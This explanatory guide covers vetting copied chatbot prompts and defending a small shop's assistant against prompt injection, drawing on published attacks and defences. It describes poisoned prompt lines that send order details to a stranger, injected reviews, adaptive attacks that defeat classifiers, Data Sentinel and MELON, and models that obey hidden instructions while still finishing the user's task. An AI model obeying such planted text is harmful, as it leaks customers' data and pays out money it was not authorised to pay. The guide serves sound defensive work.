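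Copied prompts are so common, at least among users of the plugin that Kaya and colleagues call P1, that breached assistants will sometimes be using one by coincidence. To show that the copied prompt was at fault, an investigator would have to repeat the attack against a different prompt on the same model. The result could also depend on the type of harm, since stricter wording in the simulated shop helped against task hijacking but not against tool hijacking.

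A deliberately poisoned prompt would be harder still to recognise, because the conversation log would contain no attack. The customer would ask an ordinary question, and the assistant would give a wrong link or send an email that nobody requested. The owner of the kitchenware shop could easily mistake this for an error like the one Air Canada's chatbot made. She would have no reason to suspect the second page of her prompt unless she read it.

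## How to review an outside prompt before it goes live

The owner of the kitchenware shop could review her copied prompt in an afternoon, and most of the work needs no technical skill. She has to find out exactly what the text contains and decide which parts to keep. Then she has to test the result, because reading a prompt doesn't show how a model will respond to it.

### Getting to the plain text

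Before she judges the wording, the owner makes sure she has the whole text and nothing else.

1. She records the source: the address of the library page, the author's account name, the date, and an untouched copy of what she took. If someone publishes a warning about this prompt next year, she can then tell that it concerns her shop.

2. She imports plain text only. She pastes the words into a plain-text file and leaves behind any model settings, server address or tool definitions that the library supplies with them. Developers who pull prompts from a hub can easily get this wrong. LangChain's *pull_prompt*, the reference page for the LangSmith function that does it, describes a setting that stops a prompt from requesting keys stored in the program's environment. But the setting covers only explicit requests. A model object that the program builds from the prompt's settings may still pick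 up the company's OpenAI key by itself.

3. She reveals invisible characters. Many programmers' text editors can show them, and a short script can list every character outside the ordinary letters, digits and punctuation. Some will be legitimate, such as pound signs or the accents in "crème brûlée". She deletes any she can't explain, and looks for long runs of random-looking letters, which may be an encoded sentence. *AttackEval* (2026) uses both signs in a simulated filter for an email assistant. Retyping the two pages by hand would also get rid of invisible characters, and she would have to read every line.

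### Whom does each line serve?

She now goes through the instructions one at a time and asks who gains if the assistant obeys. Suppose the two pages include these four, among others:

| What the line tells the assistant | Who gains | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Be friendly and use the shop's name | The shop and its customers | Keeps it |
| Do everything possible to leave the customer happy | Anyone who complains, now that there is a refund tool | Replaces it with conditions for a refund |
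| A worked example that counts 30 days from the order date | Nobody, since it is another shop's policy | Changes it to the delivery date |
| Email a copy of each order summary to an outside address for "quality checks" | A stranger | Discards the whole prompt |

Deleting only the last line would be a mistake. Its author wanted customers' details, and he may have put a subtler instruction elsewhere.

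The worked example is the easiest of the four to miss because nothing about it looks suspicious. The reviewer has to work through it for a parcel that arrived late and compare the result with her own policy. She should check conditions just as carefully. If the prompt treats orders above 200 pounds differently and she can't explain why, she should remove the condition.

### Slots and tools

For each slot, she writes down who supplies the text and which role it has. In the copied template, both slots sit inside the system prompt:

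| Slot | Who writes the text | Role in the template | Role after the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Anyone who posts on the site | System | Tool |
| Customer's message | The customer | System | User |

She may not be able to make both changes. Kaya and colleagues found that some plugins put website text under the system role, and an owner can't necessarily change that. If her plugin does this, she can keep reviews out of the pages the assistant collects. The map should also include text that arrives without a slot, such as the delivery note that comes back with an order.

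The list of tools is short, but it is the part that a copied prompt is least likely to cover. Of the prompts that Kaya and colleagues recovered from live sites, 97 per cent told the assistant to refuse questions outside its scope, while the common templates had no rules about tools. For each tool, the owner notes the worst it could do and what prevents that:

- The order tool can show any customer's order to anyone, and nothing prevents it.
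- The refund tool can pay 50 pounds to someone with no claim. The code enforces the ceiling, but only the prompt says who deserves a refund.
- The email tool can send anything to anyone, and nothing prevents it.

The reviewer can add instructions, such as one telling the model to use the email tool only to write to the address on the order. This is worth ten minutes, since rewritten tool instructions helped in Kaya and colleagues' simulated shop. However, the model may still not follow them, so she should mark these limits as missing from the code.

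### Keeping the approved copy

The owner saves the finished text as a single file with the date and her name. A developer would put it under version control, software that keeps every earlier version of a file and records who changed it. The assistant should load only this copy. The running program should not have permission to write to the file, and no tool should let the model edit its own instructions.

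An agency that insists on fetching prompts from a hub can pin them, as LangChain recommends, by requesting a specific commit (an identifier for one saved version) instead of the latest version. Pinning keeps the text from changing, but it protects the shop only if someone has read the pinned version.

Many chatbot plugins store the prompt in a dashboard, which may not keep a history of changes. The owner can still compare the dashboard's text with her file about once a month and limit who can log in.

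### Testing on a private copy

She should test a copy of the assistant with invented orders, a refund tool that moves no money and an email tool that writes only to her. The tests fall into three groups:

- Ordinary questions: a chipped lid, a late parcel, the width of a pan, a refund that the policy doesn't allow. These show whether the review broke anything.
- Direct injections: messages in which a customer announces a new refund rule, claims to work for the shop or asks for someone else's order.
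- Indirect injections: a test review, on the private copy of a product page, that tells the assistant to do something harmless and easy to spot, such as emailing a second address of her own. She then asks an innocent question about the product and checks that the search fetched the review.

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), a benchmark of customer service assistants, offers a pattern for the second group. The researchers gave five models the same scenarios with five families of direct injection and kept each model's settings fixed. But they switched off tools and retrieval, through which the kitchenware shop could lose the most.

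The owner also has to look at the tool calls, because a good reply can accompany a successful attack. *SecPO* (2026) describes 140 attacks that succeeded against a model trained to resist them, and in 75 the model also completed the user's task. In one case, a project file told a coding agent to write an extra program with a weak method of scrambling data, and the agent did so while making the repair the user wanted. The customer with the chipped lid could get a polite and correct answer while her order details go to a stranger.

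A failed attack is informative only if the attack can work at all. *SearchInject* (2026) presents a filter built to keep hostile pages out of a model's search results, and reports tests of 104 hostile texts on two small models. The tests confirmed no hijacks with the filter on or off, so the paper does not claim that the filter reduced attacks. The shop's owner should run each attack against her old prompt too, because an attack that fails against both prompts is no evidence that the new one is better.

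### Why 20 clean runs are weak evidence

Software usually picks a model's next word partly at random, so the same test can pass at ten o'clock and fail at five past. Suppose the owner runs her test review 20 times and the attack never works. If its true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5 per cent of the time satisfies

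(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 20 runs it gives an upper bound of about 15 per cent, and the exact equation gives 13.9. So the owner could get 20 clean runs even if the attack works one time in seven. An attack that works one time in 20 would pass her test 36 per cent of the time, and someone who tried it 50 times on the live assistant would have a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the upper bound to 1 per cent, she needs 300 clean runs.

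Published studies face the same limit. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports two attacks that never succeeded in 144 cases against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and gives a range of 0 to 2.6 per cent for the true rate. This is slightly wider than the rule of three suggests because the researchers used a more cautious formula. Comparing rates is harder still. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) used 24 runs per setting, which left a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. A test of that size could not show whether a new sentence in the prompt had cut the attack success rate from 30 to 20 per cent.

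The formula also assumes that the runs resemble the attacks the shop will face, but 20 runs of one text show only how the assistant handles that text. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* tested a very small open model, which obeyed planted text half the time when the text invoked the document's owner but only 4 per cent of the time when the text posed as an urgent system notice. She would learn more from 60 runs spread over 20 differently worded reviews than from 60 runs of one review.

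Real attackers may persist for much longer. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports on a public contest to get hostile emails past an assistant's defences. Teams that eventually succeeded first failed an average of 89 times against a classifier that screened the text, and 506 times against a language model acting as judge. The number of failures varied enormously between teams, and some got through far sooner. An owner typing by hand can't make that many attempts, but an agency can write a script that runs a few hundred tests overnight.

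### When to test again

The owner should repeat the tests whenever she edits the prompt, updates the plugin or lets the assistant read a new kind of page. A new tool needs its own tests, since the earlier ones can't cover it.

A change of model calls for repeating the full set of tests. In Kaya and colleagues' simulated shop, an ordinary customer message hijacked the notification tool in every run on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but in only 2 of 30 runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in none on Claude Sonnet 4, though all three models come from Anthropic. An owner who switched from Sonnet to Haiku to save money could lose most of her protection without changing the prompt. Providers also sometimes update a model without changing its name, so she should choose a dated version if her plugin offers one, and otherwise repeat the tests every few months.

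### How much can wording achieve?

Adding a rule to the prompt after a failed test sometimes helps a great deal. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) tested models that report the verdict of a solver, a program that checks logical formulas. A hardened system prompt, which told the model to trust the verdict and distrust the accompanying notes, cut the average success rate of injections from 61 to 14 per cent. The rate fell from 28 to 1 per cent on a Qwen model, but only from 54 to 24 per cent on a Llama model. Against an injection written with the hardened prompt in mind, the average rate rose to 43 per cent. Attackers can write such injections for a prompt taken from a public library because they can read it too.

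Models also tend to follow rules less reliably as a prompt gains more of them. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, added between 1 and 20 rules of the form "if this happens, output that" to the prompt of a real adventure game. They triggered the rules with prepared messages and checked the replies by program, running 100 tests at each setting. All five models followed a few rules reasonably well, but performance fell towards zero as the rules accumulated, although OpenAI's o3-mini did comparatively well. The tests involved no attacks or conflicting rules. Real prompts in the researchers' collection had 5.1 such rules on average, so many shops' prompts would be at the easier end of the test.

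Newer models cope with more. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five of them for a short essay that obeyed 10 to 160 rules at once, about length, opening and closing words, and words to use or avoid. The table shows the percentage of essays that broke no rule:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 75 | 24 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92 | 83 | 31 | 2 |
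| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 59 | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 73 | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 59 | 35 | 9 | 1 |

This is a harsh measure, since one wrong word among 40 rules counts as failure. If slips were independent, Sonnet 5's 24 per cent would mean it followed each rule about 96 per cent of the time. Eliav's preprint has not been peer reviewed. Its essay rules also apply to every sentence, whereas most of a shop's rules matter only occasionally. Still, an assistant that broke the refund rule in 4 per cent of relevant conversations would cost the shop money. Eliav found no reliable gain from Markdown formatting. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user message helped two models and hurt two others.

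The position of a rule matters too, though the better position again depends on the model. According to *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models followed rules near the start of a list more reliably, while Claude and Gemini models did better with later ones. Nearly all of them followed noticeably fewer rules once a prompt had more than 15. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a survey of such studies, reports that adherence also drops as a conversation continues, by more than 11 per cent between the first and last turn for a single rule and more than 38 per cent for several.

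The kitchenware shop's owner would do better to cut the rules about tone than to add a sixth warning about tricks. She should also test the refund rule at the end of a long conversation, since her first tests will probably all use short conversations.

### What prompt scanners catch and miss

Several companies sell or give away scanners that look for hostile text. The published tests cover agent skills, which combine instructions with scripts, so they are only a rough guide to how a scanner would handle a two-page customer service prompt in plain English.

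*The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) compared scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. Cisco's Skill Scanner caught 73 of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the harmless ones. OSS-Detect-Backdoor flagged only 17 harmless skills but caught just 26 malicious ones. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) ran Cisco's scanner in a different configuration on a different collection, where it caught 6.5 per cent of the malicious skills and almost never flagged a harmless one. A scanner's detection and false alarm rates seem to depend heavily on where its users set the threshold for an alarm.

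False alarms matter because malicious skills are rare. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that 0.16 per cent of the skills in two registries were malicious, a rate that would mean 16 in every 10,000. A scanner that matched Cisco's first set of results would catch about 15 of those 16 but also flag roughly 5,500 harmless skills, so about one alarm in 380 would be right.

Scanners also seldom agree. *Context Matters* compared five of them on 27,111 skills and found only 33 that all five flagged. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) examined 35,600 skills that at least one of three scanners had flagged, and 81.9 per cent had been flagged by only one. The tools disagree partly because they look for different things. VirusTotal, which is best known for detecting malware, flagged 72.8 per cent of the skills that the registry judged malicious. NVIDIA's SkillSpector flagged 6.8 per cent of those but 75.3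 per cent of the skills judged suspicious.

A scanner may flag a file that contains an injection for the wrong reason. *SkillSecurer* (2026) therefore checks whether the evidence a scanner gives concerns the planted injection or an unrelated part of the file, which is a fairer test than counting alarms.

For the shop, a scanner could plausibly find invisible characters, encoded text or an outside email address. It wouldn't flag a worked example that counts 30 days from the wrong date, and Pham and Le's subtly worded prompts mostly got past automatic filters. A flagged passage is worth rereading, but the owner can't assume a prompt is safe because the scanner found nothing.

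### What official guidance asks

Official advice on AI supply chains focuses on models and data. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* explains that machine learning extends the risks of outside software to third-party models and training data. OWASP also recommends an AI bill of materials, a signed inventory of an application's components. According to SC Media, it covers every model, plug-in, adapter, training file and third-party dependency. That list does not name prompts, although a prompt from a public library is a third-party dependency in the ordinary sense.

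Two government agencies address related problems. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence supply chain vulnerabilities* covers models, data, tools and platforms, and its first example is a plugin that contains harmful instructions, which is close to a poisoned prompt. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns about developers who combine "their own instructions with untrusted content", as David C puts it, whereas the kitchenware shop's instructions came from someone else.

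The most direct advice, from OSV's advisory on the LangSmith flaw, is to review a prompt like code. The advisory leaves the organisation responsible for protecting its keys, managing staff access and reading prompts before they go live. A small shop has no code review process to copy, but it can record the source, date and reviewer of its prompt in whatever supplier list it keeps.

### Does a review give false comfort?

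A sceptic could argue that reviewing the prompt makes the shop less safe, because the owner files an approved copy and stops worrying. Customers can still send hostile messages or plant them in product reviews, and careful wording doesn't give the model the security boundary that David C says it lacks.

The sceptic is right about injection, so the owner should record "no successes in 60 runs" rather than "safe" in the test results. But the review deals with harms that a filter on customers' messages would not catch, and it covers some more thoroughly than others.

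Reducing an outside prompt to plain text removes executable settings, which could redirect the shop's traffic or load an object into its software. It also removes unsafe slots if the plugin lets the owner move customers' text out of the system prompt. That text can still influence the model, but it no longer has the developer's authority.

Review makes hostile instructions less likely but doesn't rule them out. A careful reader will find an instruction to email a stranger, but will probably miss a prompt like the one that made a model wrongly call Christian Doppler German. A shop owner would remove this risk by writing her own short prompt, and for a shop with three tools that may take less time than reviewing someone else's.

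Adding missing limits to a prompt reduces the risk but does not remove it. The owner can write that a refund requires a damaged item, and the model will usually comply, but the refund tool will still pay whenever the model calls it.

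## Filters and system designs that limit the harm

A careful review improves the kitchenware shop's prompt, but the model still decides when to use the refund tool. Software around the model can help in two ways. Filters try to recognise and stop attacks. Restrictive designs assume that some attacks will fool the model, so they limit what it can do afterwards.

### How filters look for injected instructions

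The simplest filter is a classifier, a small model that reads a text and returns the probability that it contains an attack. Meta's PromptGuard is an example. The software blocks the text if the probability is above a threshold, such as 0.5. Developers train classifiers on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks, and can put one in front of any assistant.

Classifiers tend to learn the wording of known attacks. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the classifier PromptGuard on a benchmark that hides instructions in tool results. Against GPT-4o, plain instructions succeeded 34.4 per cent of the time without the classifier and 33.8 per cent with it. When the same instructions came with an emphatic demand to ignore all earlier ones, PromptGuard cut the attack success rate from 38.6 to 0.1 per cent. An attacker could therefore get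 past it by leaving out the demand.

The same team's defence, DataFilter, deletes the hostile part of a text and passes on the rest. It is a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that the team retrained to take the user's request u and the untrusted data x and output the clean data x_clean. As with StruQ, training raises the probability of the right output, here by minimising −log p(x_clean | u, x). The team built the training examples from about 19,000 ordinary tasks. They kept one untouched copy of each, so that the model would learn to leave harmless data alone, and inserted an instruction from another task into three more copies. Early versions deleted the instruction but then made up an ending for the text, which the team corrected by adding examples that break off in the middle.

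DataFilter needs the user's request because some instructions in data are harmless. A product page may include an instruction to season a pan before its first use, and a customer who asks about pan care needs that sentence. A version trained without the request blocked every attack on AgentDojo, a public test bed with 97 tasks for agents, but it deleted many harmless instructions. With the request, DataFilter cut the attack success rate from over 40 per cent to about 2 per cent on average across several benchmarks, while usefulness fell by about 1 per cent. It added less than 0.6 seconds and a twentieth of a US cent to each task.

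A monitor works later, when the model has proposed an action. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, describe one with two stages:

1. AgentWatcher finds the text behind the action. It uses attention weights, internal numbers that indicate roughly how much each earlier token contributes to a later one. It averages the weights over the whole proposed action, finds the three short passages with the highest scores, and keeps some of the text around each.
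2. A second language model receives these passages, the user's request, the proposed action and a list of rules. One rule counts any text that tries to take control away from the user's task as an injection. Another exempts instructions that the task requires. The second model gives a brief reason and a verdict.

The AgentWatcher monitor cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 22 per cent to 1 per cent or less, with GPT-4o mini as the assistant. The assistant completed 71 per cent of ordinary tasks with the monitor and 73 per cent without it. Each check took about eight seconds, so the developers suggest running it only before risky actions, which for the shop would be refunds and emails.

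The monitor did less well on AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, coding and everyday tasks. No attack succeeded, but the assistant completed only 48.3 per cent of the tasks. In one task, the user wanted a pencil set, and her inbox contained an email from someone called Alice asking her to buy a light bulb and giving a password for the payment. The monitor flagged the email as an injection. The benchmark counts this as a mistake, although a thief could have sent the same email.

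DataFilter and AgentWatcher both treat the user's request as trustworthy, so they can protect the customer with the chipped lid from a reviewer, but not the shop from a customer who asks for money he is not owed. Like other filters, they also would not catch a poisoned system prompt.

### Most alarms are false

Suppose the shop's assistant holds 20,000 chats in a year and 20 of them are hostile. A filter catches 90 per cent of the hostile chats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. The year then looks like this:

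- Real alarms: 20 × 0.90 = 18
- False alarms: 19,980 × 0.01 ≈ 200
- Share of alarms that are real: 18 ÷ 218 ≈ 8 per cent

Only about one alarm in 12 is real, although the filter wrongly flags just 1 per cent of honest customers. As with the scanners for agent skills, honest cases are so common that even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than real ones.

A filter that caught all 20 hostile chats would still raise 200 false alarms, so most of its alerts would be false. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would help far more, because the filter would then raise about 20 false alarms and 18 real ones.

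The harm from false alarms depends on how the business handles flagged chats. The owner of a small shop can read 218 alarms a year, which is about four a week. But if the software ends every flagged chat, it turns away 200 honest customers a year. A company with 20,000 chats a day would need someone to read 218 flagged chats daily, which takes over seven hours at two minutes each. A reasonable compromise is to let a flagged chat continue with the refund and email tools switched off until someone has reviewed it.

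### Attackers who know the defence

The 90 per cent detection rate in this example is generous, because most published rates come from fixed collections of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. Most of these defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, raised the success rate above 90 per cent for most of the defences.

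Their automated attacks run in a loop. A program proposes several attack texts, scores each by how the defended system responds, and uses the best to write the next batch. The team also held an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

Defences that only change the prompt failed badly. On AgentDojo, marking untrusted text with delimiters and repeating the user's task after the data had each kept the success rate of fixed attacks as low as 1 per cent. The loop raised the success rate against both defences above 95 per cent. Classifiers did little better. The attack beat PromptGuard, Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor more than 90 per cent of the time, and PIGuard 71 per cent of the time.

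Two other defences rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspicious text, and raises an alarm if the model fails. The attackers beat it by redefining the words of the original task instead of replacing the task. MELON runs the assistant a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and treats any tool call that occurs in both runs as a sign of injection. The automated attack beat MELON 76 per cent of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked. When the attacker did know, they could write text that was hostile only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95 per cent.

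Many successful injections presented the hostile action as a routine step that company policy required, without telling the model to ignore anything. A classifier could only flag these by also flagging many ordinary messages about company policy.

These rates don't predict how often attacks on the shop would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker plenty of computing power, and in the tests of classifiers the attacker also saw the filter's confidence score after every attempt. A customer sees only the assistant's reply, and few people would spend days of computing on a 50-pound refund. But the contestants, who had only limited feedback, together broke every scenario in a subset where the automated search broke 69 per cent. An attack on a popular chatbot plugin would also work on thousands of sites, so it would justify more effort.

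One of the study's researchers later ran the automated search against DataFilter. The table combines his results with those of Wang, Chen and colleagues for fixed attacks on AgentDojo, all in per cent:

| Defence | Strongest fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 100 | 81.4 |
| PromptGuard | 35.7 | 94 | 71.1 |
| Delimiters around the data | 32.1 | 99 | 77.3 |
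| Task repeated after the data | 21.8 | 95 | 82.5 |
| PromptArmor (GPT-4.1 finds and removes injections) | 2.5 | 93 | 72.2 |
| DataFilter | 1.2 | 83 | 79.4 |

DataFilter did best against both kinds of attack, but 83 per cent is little protection. The team's handwritten attempts to trick it succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time, so the filter would probably stop someone who spends an evening trying to get past it. Nasr and colleagues also think filters have some value against crude attacks.

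Later studies have mostly confirmed the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a range of defences on a small Qwen model. The highest attack success rate for each defence averaged 21.7 per cent with fixed attacks and 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones. The gap on a Llama model was 11.5 percentage points. Both gaps are smaller than Nasr and colleagues found, perhaps because Nasr's team chose and tuned an attack for each defence.

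A failed adaptive attack can also mislead. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method, ran an automated attacker against its defended models. In most set-ups the attacker never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from, and the paper declines to count this as evidence of robustness. AgentWatcher applied a less strict standard, reporting adaptive success rates of 3 to 9 per cent from four handwritten tricks and two automated methods on one set of coding tasks.

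Current models can still be broken too. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon was both the most robust model and the strongest attacker. Even so, 13 per cent of attacks against it succeeded when the attacker had 150 queries, and 34 per cent succeeded at the largest budget. Gray Swan's tracker had recorded a failure rate of 2.3 per cent for the same model within 15 attempts. The scenarios differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the attacker's persistence.

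Researchers disagree about whether combining filters would help. Nasr and colleagues bypassed every detector they evaluated, even when they combined several. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that several independent kinds of detector are harder to evade together than one stronger detector, especially if they use properties that an attacker cannot easily change, such as where a text came from. Both could be right, because classifiers trained on similar attacks share weaknesses, whereas software can record a text's source directly.

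*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations with an automated attacker, which launched more than 20,000 attacks to make a model reveal secrets from its input. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a check in ordinary application code that examined each reply before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Code can search for the exact text of a known secret, but it can't catch false statements about product returns this way because nobody can list all the possible wordings in advance.

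### Fifty tries at 5 per cent

An attack that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries, because 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that its assistant resists 95 per cent of attacks, even though a customer who kept trying for an afternoon would very likely get through.

Real tries are not fully independent. Measured rates climb more slowly than this calculation predicts, but still steeply, as the results for Claude Opus 4.5 showed.

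Adding the filter that catches 90 per cent of hostile messages lowers the chance of success per try to 0.5 per cent, if its mistakes are unrelated to the model's. An attacker then has a 22 per cent chance of at least one success in 50 tries, and needs about 500 tries to get back to 92 per cent. The filter alone therefore means ten times as many tries, which is a minor obstacle for an attacker using a script.

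The filter is much more useful if the software also counts alarms. Suppose it locks the refund tool for an account after three. Each try raises an alarm with probability 0.9 and succeeds with probability 0.005, so the chance of a success before the third alarm is

1 − (0.9 ÷ 0.905)³ ≈ 1.6 per cent

A limit on attempts reduces the harm more than a better classifier would, even though an attacker can open more accounts, or practise on a copy of the assistant if its prompt is in a public library. The limit would seldom cost honest customers their access to the tool, though someone whose writing style triggers the filter once may well trigger it again.

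### Six designs that assume the model will be fooled

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with today's models. They propose building agents for particular jobs, designed so that untrusted text an agent has taken in cannot trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six patterns for doing this.

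1. Action-selector. The model only chooses from a fixed list of actions, and their results never return to it. A customer who asks about her parcel gets a link to her last order. A hostile review has no effect because the model never receives it. The customer can still trigger any action on the list, so every one of them has to be safe.

2. Plan-then-execute. The model fixes its list of tool calls before it receives any outside text. If the customer asks for her order summary by email, the plan is to look up the order and then send an email. A hostile delivery note can't add a refund to that plan, but it can change the wording of the email. The pattern doesn't protect against hostile text in the customer's own request.

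3. Map-reduce. A separate copy of the model, with no tools, handles each outside document and returns something tightly limited, such as yes or no. Ordinary code, or another model, combines the results. For product reviews, each copy reads one review and fills in fixed categories such as "easy to use". A hostile review can then misreport only itself, which its author could also do by writing a dishonest review.

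4. Dual LLM. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Willison proposed the pattern in 2023. Suppose a customer pastes in a long delivery email. The quarantined model finds the tracking number, and the software stores it under a name such as `$VAR`. The privileged model can pass `$VAR` to a tool without ever receiving its contents. The number may be wrong, but it can't act as an instruction to the model that controls the tools.

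5. Code-then-execute. The privileged model writes a short program that calls tools and sends untrusted text to quarantined models. The program can express more complicated plans than a list can. As with plan-then-execute, hostile text can still alter the content that passes through.

6. Context-minimisation. The software removes text from the model's input once it has done its job. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to grant a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database search, and the software then deletes the customer's message. The model writes its answer from the search results alone, so the instruction about the discount has gone.

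### The paper's customer service case

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examine a support chatbot for a furniture retailer that answers questions about opening hours, promotions, product dimensions and assembly. It also does things that customers could do themselves on the website, such as filing a return, booking an installation or cancelling an order.

These designs assume that a retailer's stored pages contain no product reviews. An attack in those pages would then have to come from an employee, whom the company could presumably identify. A retailer with too many pages to check by hand could still run a detector over them.

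The remaining danger is the customer's message, since a customer might try to return someone else's order. The system can prevent this without relying on the model, either by asking for the customer's login details when the model attempts an action or by making other people's data inaccessible for the whole session.

A customer can also do damage unknowingly by pasting in a prompt from an attacker. The prompt might make the chatbot look up her data and put it in the address of a link or image. If she clicks the link or her browser loads the image, the data goes to the attacker's server. Finally, someone may coax the chatbot into saying something absurd or insulting and post a screenshot. In health care and finance, advertising rules may restrict what a chatbot can say about competitors.

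Because of these last risks, the paper regards keeping the chatbot on the subject of furniture as the largest problem, and it compares three designs:

- A topic classifier decides whether each message is about furniture, and the chatbot refuses the rest. It refuses a few honest questions by mistake. It also gives one verdict per message, so an attacker can put a question about sofas and an unrelated request in the same message.
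- An action-selector compares each message with a list of approved requests and runs the closest one. To measure closeness, the software converts texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. An attacker can manipulate the match, but every request on the list is safe to run. An honest customer with an unforeseen question gets no help.
- Context-minimisation helps if a model has to summarise or format the result. It receives only the cleaned-up request and the result, so the customer's original wording can't make it add a hostile link.

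Unlike this retailer, the kitchenware shop stores pages that include reviews. The paper's separate case on product reviews uses map-reduce, and the shop would need to combine the two designs.

### CaMeL and the Rule of Two

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known code-then-execute system. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against written policies. The policy for sending email, as Wang, Zou and colleagues summarise it, requires that the user supplied the recipients and that all of them may read the contents.

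If the shop's assistant worked this way, an address from a planted review would be labeled with its source, and the interpreter would block anything being sent to it, whether or not the review had influenced any model's output.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens, and developers have to rewrite their agents to use it.

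CaMeL also has gaps. Its creators showed that information can leak through side channels, for example when an outsider can infer a private fact from whether the program took a certain step. Wang, Zou and colleagues note that a policy restricting who can receive an email won't stop an attacker from putting a phishing advertisement into an email to an approved recipient. The most important gap is that CaMeL is designed for a trusted user. That suits a personal assistant, whose user has no reason to attack it, but some of a shop's customers do have reason to attack its support assistant.

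Narisetty and colleagues also warn that the evidence for such systems comes mainly from fixed attacks, the kind of test that made filters look strong. They ran a small adaptive test on Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and values. On a small Qwen model, Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack designed with Progent in mind reached only 2.6 per cent. The result is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one handwritten attack on a weak model. A language model writes Progent's rules, so an attacker could target that step, but a shop with three tools can write the rules itself.

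In October 2025, Meta offered a simpler guide called the Agents Rule of Two. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

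The kitchenware shop's assistant has all three. A support assistant can't give up untrustworthy input, because every customer message is untrustworthy. The owner could remove either the refund and email tools or the order tool, or put a check between the model and its actions. The rule is easy to apply but coarse, since it treats a refund tool with a 50-pound limit the same as one with no limit.

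### Redesigning the shop's assistant

Five changes would put those checks into the kitchenware shop's software:

1. The customer's identity comes from her login. The order tool runs `SELECT status FROM orders WHERE order_number = ? AND customer_id = ?`. The model supplies the order number, and the website supplies the customer's identity from her login session, which nothing in the chat can change. A customer who bought without an account gets a one-time link at the email address on her order.

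2. Refund limits sit in code. The tool checks that the order belongs to this customer, that the parcel arrived within the last 30 days and that the shop has not already refunded the item. It pays no more than she paid, only to the card she used, and at most 50 pounds per customer per year. The last limit matters because of the 92 per cent. With a ceiling per refund but not per customer, someone who finds a working attack can repeat it.

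3. Email goes only to the address on file. The tool no longer accepts an address, so the model has nowhere to put a stranger's. The model picks one of a few standard messages, such as an order summary or a returns label. Customers change their address on the account page, after confirming through the old one. A check of this kind was missing when thieves took over Instagram accounts.

4. The chat window escapes every reply before displaying it, so that code in a reply appears as text. It also removes images and any link that leads outside the shop's own site, which closes the route through web addresses in the furniture case.

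5. A person approves exceptions. A refund above the limit, a late return or a customer who has lost her old mailbox goes to the owner. Her screen shows the order from the database, the sum and the customer's photograph of the lid. It does not rely on the model's summary, because an attacker may have influenced that. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe requests, so the list of exceptions has to stay short.

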